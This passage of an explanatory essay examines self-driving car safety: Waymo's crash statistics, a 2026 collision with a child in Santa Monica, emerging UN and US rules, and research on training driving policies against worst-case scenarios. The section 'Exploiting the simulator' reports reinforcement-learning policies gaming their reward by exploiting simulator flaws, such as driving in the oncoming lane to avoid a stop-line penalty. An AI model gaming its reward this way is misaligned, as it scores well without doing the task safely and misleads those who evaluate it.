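In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) counted every contact during the operations they studied, along with simulated contacts that would have happened if a human operator had not taken over. Waymo's cars never left the road or hit a fixed object, both of which are common in human driving. Difficult situations created by other drivers still led to collisions, which Schwall and colleagues took as a reminder that there is a limit to the collisions a self-driving car can avoid while it shares the road with people.

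### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the child stood up and walked to the pavement. Waymo later told NHTSA that the injuries were minor.

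An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. A small advantage in reaction time is enough to produce that difference. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the modelled driver starts braking about a third of a second after the car. That is a plausible gap between software and a person, though the 14 mph estimate is Waymo's own. The company described its model as peer-reviewed, but it published the result within five days of the crash, so the review can only have covered the model, not this use of it.

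The comparison puts both drivers in the same situation, presumably at the same speed, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. When it opened an investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency said it would examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", as quoted in techyes' *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* (2026), a repost of a news report.

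A little less speed would have mattered a lot. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped, in that distance, from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\ \text{mph}$$

If the Waymo had approached about 1 mph slower and begun to brake at the same point, it might have stopped just short of the child. The modelled driver, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, would have needed to approach at about 13 mph to stop in time. These figures are rough because they ignore the child's own movement, but they mean that a driver can make up for a slower reaction by slowing down 4 mph beforehand.

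NIEON thus sets a high standard for attention, which real drivers often lack, but requires little foresight. Whether a crash was preventable depends on when the comparison starts. The Waymo did better than the model if the comparison starts when the child appears. But if it starts at the end of the street, with the school and the double-parked cars in view, a careful driver might have avoided the crash altogether.

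In the merge, too, a driver on the freeway can often see a slow car coming down the ramp several seconds before it moves over. If the ego vehicle had slowed to 27 metres per second by the time that car moved over, with the same 20-metre gap, even the first UN driver would have avoided the collision. To teach a policy this caution, a training scene has to begin before the danger appears, and the policy has to lose points for a collision even if nobody could have avoided it in the last second.

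### What the law requires

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take the form of a binding regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, and a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

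The binding version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise, it should take effect around the end of January 2027. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who also expects January.

The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but they don't specify that driver's reaction time or braking rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says a manufacturer must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case includes evidence about rare scenarios. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated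 Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The manufacturer also has to explain what it means by a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows the manufacturer to use a reference driver, an approach based on the car's behaviour, or both, without favouring any of these options. Two companies could therefore hold their cars to different standards in the same merge, and the authority would have to notice the difference.

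Carmakers have objected to this vagueness too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, supports the rules overall but told NHTSA that the human standard has no measurable baseline. It also criticised a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because hidden road users and stopping distances make some collisions unavoidable. The scope of this requirement also depends on whether "cause" covers crashes between other vehicles, like the one beside the stopped Waymo on US 101.

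Regulation 157 remains more specific about the few scenarios it covers. The European Union also has rules for fully automated vehicles, which require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios".

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule required them to submit evidence about rare scenarios before putting a driverless car on the road. NHTSA can investigate and oversee recalls afterwards, as it did with Waymo. In January, the agency asked for public comments on the UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each country decides what to adopt, however, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE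 Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems.

States fill part of the gap. California's 2026 rules allow the DMV to place targeted restrictions on a company instead of suspending its whole service, and the November order that took Waymo off the state's freeways was one such restriction. To lift it, the DMV in effect requires evidence about specific rare scenarios, but it set that requirement only after the cars had failed in them.

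## Does training on worst cases make real cars safer?

A policy trained on worst cases has to pass increasingly realistic tests before we can conclude that the training makes a car safer. It should do better against the adversary used in training, against new adversaries, in dangerous scenes recorded on real roads, in a real car on a test track, and finally in public traffic. Researchers have published many results from simulation, but few from real cars.

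### From the simulator to a real car

ADV-0's policies did better in the first three tests, all in simulation. *RCG* (2025) uses records of real crashes to shape its adversaries. It reports that training against them raised driving success by an average of 9.2 per cent, also in simulation.

Even carrying improvements over to a different simulator is difficult. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two driving models, UniAD and SparseDrive, on generated dangerous scenes, then tested them in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator. UniAD had improved greatly in open-loop tests, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. It hit stationary objects less often but had slightly more frontal and side collisions. If each version of UniAD drove 2,000 runs, as SparseDrive did, a difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. SparseDrive improved much more. Better detection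 explains little of this, because the share of road users it detected, among those it had to avoid, rose only from 93.5 to 96.7 per cent.

One experiment extended to a full-scale car. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) added a parked vehicle to reconstructed street scenes, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. When the pedestrian appeared, the car was 1.1 to 2 seconds from a collision. They trained existing driving models on 500 such scenes, measured how often the models failed at each level of difficulty, and generated 400 more scenes, mostly at the levels with the most failures. After five rounds, a model called ReCogDrive avoided collisions in 76.5 per cent of the scenes kept aside for testing, up from 39 per cent.

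The researchers then put ReCogDrive in the car without further training on real roads. It passed the pedestrian safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before the extra training. With so few runs, a result at least this good would occur about 10 per cent of the time even if the training had made no difference.

The model had mainly learned to slow down before it reached the parked vehicle, and it still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. Slowing down early might have prevented the collision with the child in Santa Monica, but the UN's and Waymo's reference drivers don't require it.

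Other work uses real driving as training data. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a model on moments when a human took over from the driving system, and *DRARL* (2025) uses similar interventions. Both measure improvement on selected test cases, which cannot show whether the car crashes less in public traffic. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle learned while a person corrected it. The person had to take over more often when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles were introduced, then less often as the vehicle adapted. This shows that a car can learn outside a simulator, but the vehicle was not trained on deliberately created worst cases.

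### What the fleet figures measure

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human rate of 3.77. Over the whole distance, they had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

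The human injury rate includes the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without those crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found a similar reduction. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent, based on 64 Waymo crashes. It ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The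 researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes people would have reported, and they relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets, but they don't show why. The cars never get drunk or look at a phone, they can see in every direction, and they can call on remote staff. Worst-case training may also help, but neither study compares Waymo's cars with ones trained without it.

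A company could measure the effect by running two fleets that differ only in whether their software had this training. Suppose both drive the same distance, and training multiplies the crash rate by $r$. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the fleet without the training would need to have about

$$N\approx\frac{7.84\,(1+1/r)}{(\ln r)^2}$$

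injury crashes. If training halved the crash rate, $N$ would be 49. At 0.67 crashes per million miles, that takes about 73 million miles per fleet, which is feasible for a company of Waymo's size. If training reduced crashes by only 10 per cent, each fleet would need about 2.2 billion miles. A company might also be unwilling to put a fleet on the road that it expects to be less safe.

### What the figures leave out

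The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways because the company says it has driven only limited miles there. Its public freeway service began in November 2025, after the period IIHS studied. The 82 per cent reduction therefore cannot show whether the cars are safer than people when merging at 65 mph.

Crash rates don't include cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one beside the stopped Waymo on US 101. This makes the comparison fairer, since police records don't include an untouched human-driven car as part of a crash either. But it leaves out some of the harm a car can do by stopping in a dangerous place, although a crash does count if another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo.

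The software also changes. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that the technology may now differ from what it was when the cars drove many of those miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because, it says, most are recent and dividing them would make each comparison less reliable.

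Combining crash data from several software releases can hide a faulty one. Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, or about 13 million every four weeks. If a faulty release had doubled the injury-crash rate for four weeks, it would have caused about nine extra crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent.

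### A review of 78 serious crashes

Individual crash reports give more detail about what went wrong. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes that Waymo reported from that period, all serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
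| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Most of the 78 crashes were probably beyond Waymo's control. In 24 of the 48 crashes where a Waymo was hit from behind, it had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. But the review relies on the company's own descriptions, and a car hit from behind may have braked for no good reason. One Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Another began to move, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why.

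When the cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off.

*Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars, despite their caution, were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often. The first reduction may be smaller because some of their braking surprises other drivers, or simply because a car has less control over what happens behind it.

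The review cannot show that worst-case training caused any of these mistakes, because Waymo has not published how it trained the software. A policy trained too heavily on emergencies might stop too readily, but so might one that its developers deliberately made cautious.

### Stopping too readily

Experiments show that training on hard cases can make a model brake unnecessarily. Luo and colleagues paired each dangerous scene with a control that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left the controls out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4 per cent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. With the controls included, it braked unnecessarily in no more than 1.3 per cent of cases.

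Crash rates per run can make an overcautious policy look safer than it is. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one policy crashed in 85 to 95 per cent of its training runs, but in only 31 to 48 per cent once it began to receive less accurate information about its surroundings. The paper attributes much of this improvement to shorter, more cautious runs. For example, a policy that crashed in 90 per cent of 400-metre runs would have 2.25 crashes per kilometre, while one that crashed in 40 per cent of 100-metre runs would have 4.

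Training on dangerous scenes can make a car less useful, depending on how developers choose the scenes. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025) found that planners trained on such scenes avoided more collisions but completed less of their routes than a planner trained on recorded traffic. ADV-0's policies, however, completed more of their routes.

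A model can also learn when to start moving again. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes existing systems that use a fixed rule to nudge a stuck car forwards, which can be dangerous if something is in the way. Its model instead learned from examples of an expert taking over to restart a stopped car. When neither model used the rule, the new model's driving score was 7.25 points higher than an earlier model's, and it ran out of time less often.

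### Getting worse at ordinary driving

Training on emergencies can take time away from training on ordinary driving. Chen and colleagues varied the mix of hard and normal scenes in VILTA and got the best balance with one hard scene for every eight normal ones. Results were worse with one in two and with one in sixteen. The best mix may differ for other methods and could change as the policy improves.

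Leaving unavoidable crashes out of training also helps. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that training on adversarial scenes with a possible solution produced better driving policies than training on unrestricted attacks. Its full method also chose scenes by predicting how likely the policy was to succeed. This method brought the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 per cent with 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than ordinary adversarial training.

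Another approach leaves the original policy in control most of the time. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) adds a second network that makes brief corrections, which limits the effect on ordinary driving as long as the network intervenes only when necessary. In one recorded scene, another vehicle entered the self-driving car's path as it approached a red light, and the car crashed under the original policy. Three short corrections prevented the collision. When the researchers removed one correction at a time, removing either of the first two led to a crash, while removing the third only left less room between the vehicles.

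### Learning one kind of danger

Training on one danger may make a policy better at avoiding that danger but not others. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two policies trained in simulation to overtake another car, one with that car driving towards it. On physical cars one-tenth of normal size, the policy trained with oncoming cars avoided twice as many head-on collisions as the other. The two policies did about equally well when a car came from the side.

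*LaWanle* (2026) found a similar limit for turns. Training a policy on examples of recovering after the simulator had pushed the car off course made it better at those recoveries, but not at turns it drove by itself. In a set of 57 such turns, the retrained versions left the road in 6 to 11, while the comparison policy left it in one.

A developer can reduce this problem by varying the adversary. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the driving policy and training its opponent, to keep the policy from fitting fixed attack patterns. Alternating isn't always enough, as the forgetting in CRASH showed. ADV-0 did better against three attackers it had not trained with, which suggests that some skills carry over, although all three controlled vehicles rather than cones.

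### Exploiting the simulator

Reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that only works because of a flaw in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues, who hope to use their self-play policies on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, examined 110 red-light violations. In about 16 per cent, the policy had used the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between simulators. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. The test simulator also penalised a car that had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the intersection.

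Their early policies also took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. They then varied each simulated car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without giving the policy the size of the change. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in the test simulator because they steered too much or too little. On a freeway ramp, a car that accelerates 10 per cent less than expected could miss its gap in traffic.

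Luo and colleagues' results with a real car suggest that some of what is learned in simulation does not depend on such flaws. Liu and colleagues tested the Autoware driving system in a real car at Mcity and report that the car had a variety of crashes consistent with those in their simulations. The other vehicles were virtual, so this supports the simulation of the car more than that of the people around it. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that better results on generated scenes may not reduce the risk on real roads if those scenes are implausible.

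### When a known failure returns

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, months after the June software remedy. So even a developer with Waymo's resources can know about a failure, issue a remedy, and still not fix the problem.

Waymo has not said whether it used worst-case training for the remedy, so the new entries don't show that such training failed. Waymo may have simulated too few closures, or it may have simulated rows of cones when the cars later met patrol cars and work vehicles. The software might also have recognised a closure but given more weight to another hazard. If the car never received information about a planned closure, the fault could lie in Waymo's operations.

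Running the old and new software through simulated copies of the spring and autumn closures could narrow this down. If the new software handled only the spring closures, the fix was probably too narrow. If it failed at both, the fix had not worked even on the known cases. If it handled both, the simulation probably left out something that mattered on the road.

Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that failures often survive retraining. After five rounds of training aimed at hidden pedestrians, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate was 76.5 per cent. Adding a second skill was also harder than teaching it alone. A ReCogDrive model trained only to yield at stop signs stopped before the line in 66.7 per cent of tests, compared with 35.8 per cent for one that had trained on pedestrians before the same kind of stop-sign training. The latter kept most of what it had learned about pedestrians. A company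 that has to correct how the same software handles closed lanes, police signals and stopping places may face similar trade-offs.

### Slowing down, asking for help or staying away

A developer can also reduce risk without teaching the car to handle every hazard. Waymo first tried narrower limits, but its cars still entered closed lanes. In November it paused driverless freeway rides, which keeps those rides out of closed freeway lanes even if the car cannot recognise a closure.

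Remote staff can help a car in an unusual situation. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with the industry's best practices. But if a car classifies a closed lane as open, that error won't trigger a request for help, so staff can step in only if they are watching for closures themselves.

A self-driving car can slow down when it only suspects that something is wrong. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 99 metres to stop from 29 metres per second, but only 53 metres from 20. Slowing to 20 is also less dangerous to following traffic than stopping in the lane. A driver 60 metres behind, still travelling at 29 metres per second, would have nearly seven seconds before reaching the slower car, but only about two before reaching a stopped one.

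If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways, keeping them off freeways will lead to some extra crashes, because some passengers will travel with a human driver instead. Waymo cites RAND research which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. To apply that argument to freeways, Waymo would need to compare its cars' freeway crash rate with that of human drivers, and it has not yet published such a comparison.

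Limits on where a car may drive can also cause dangerous stops, as they did on US 101 and apparently in Miami. A car that reaches its limit on a ramp needs a better option than stopping there, such as driving slowly to the next exit. Whether a car should stay put after a crash depends on the situation. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, stopped with a woman trapped underneath, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. In Scottsdale, the Waymo should have moved off the teenager's foot but didn't. Developers who rely on a fallback therefore have to train and test that fallback on hard cases too.
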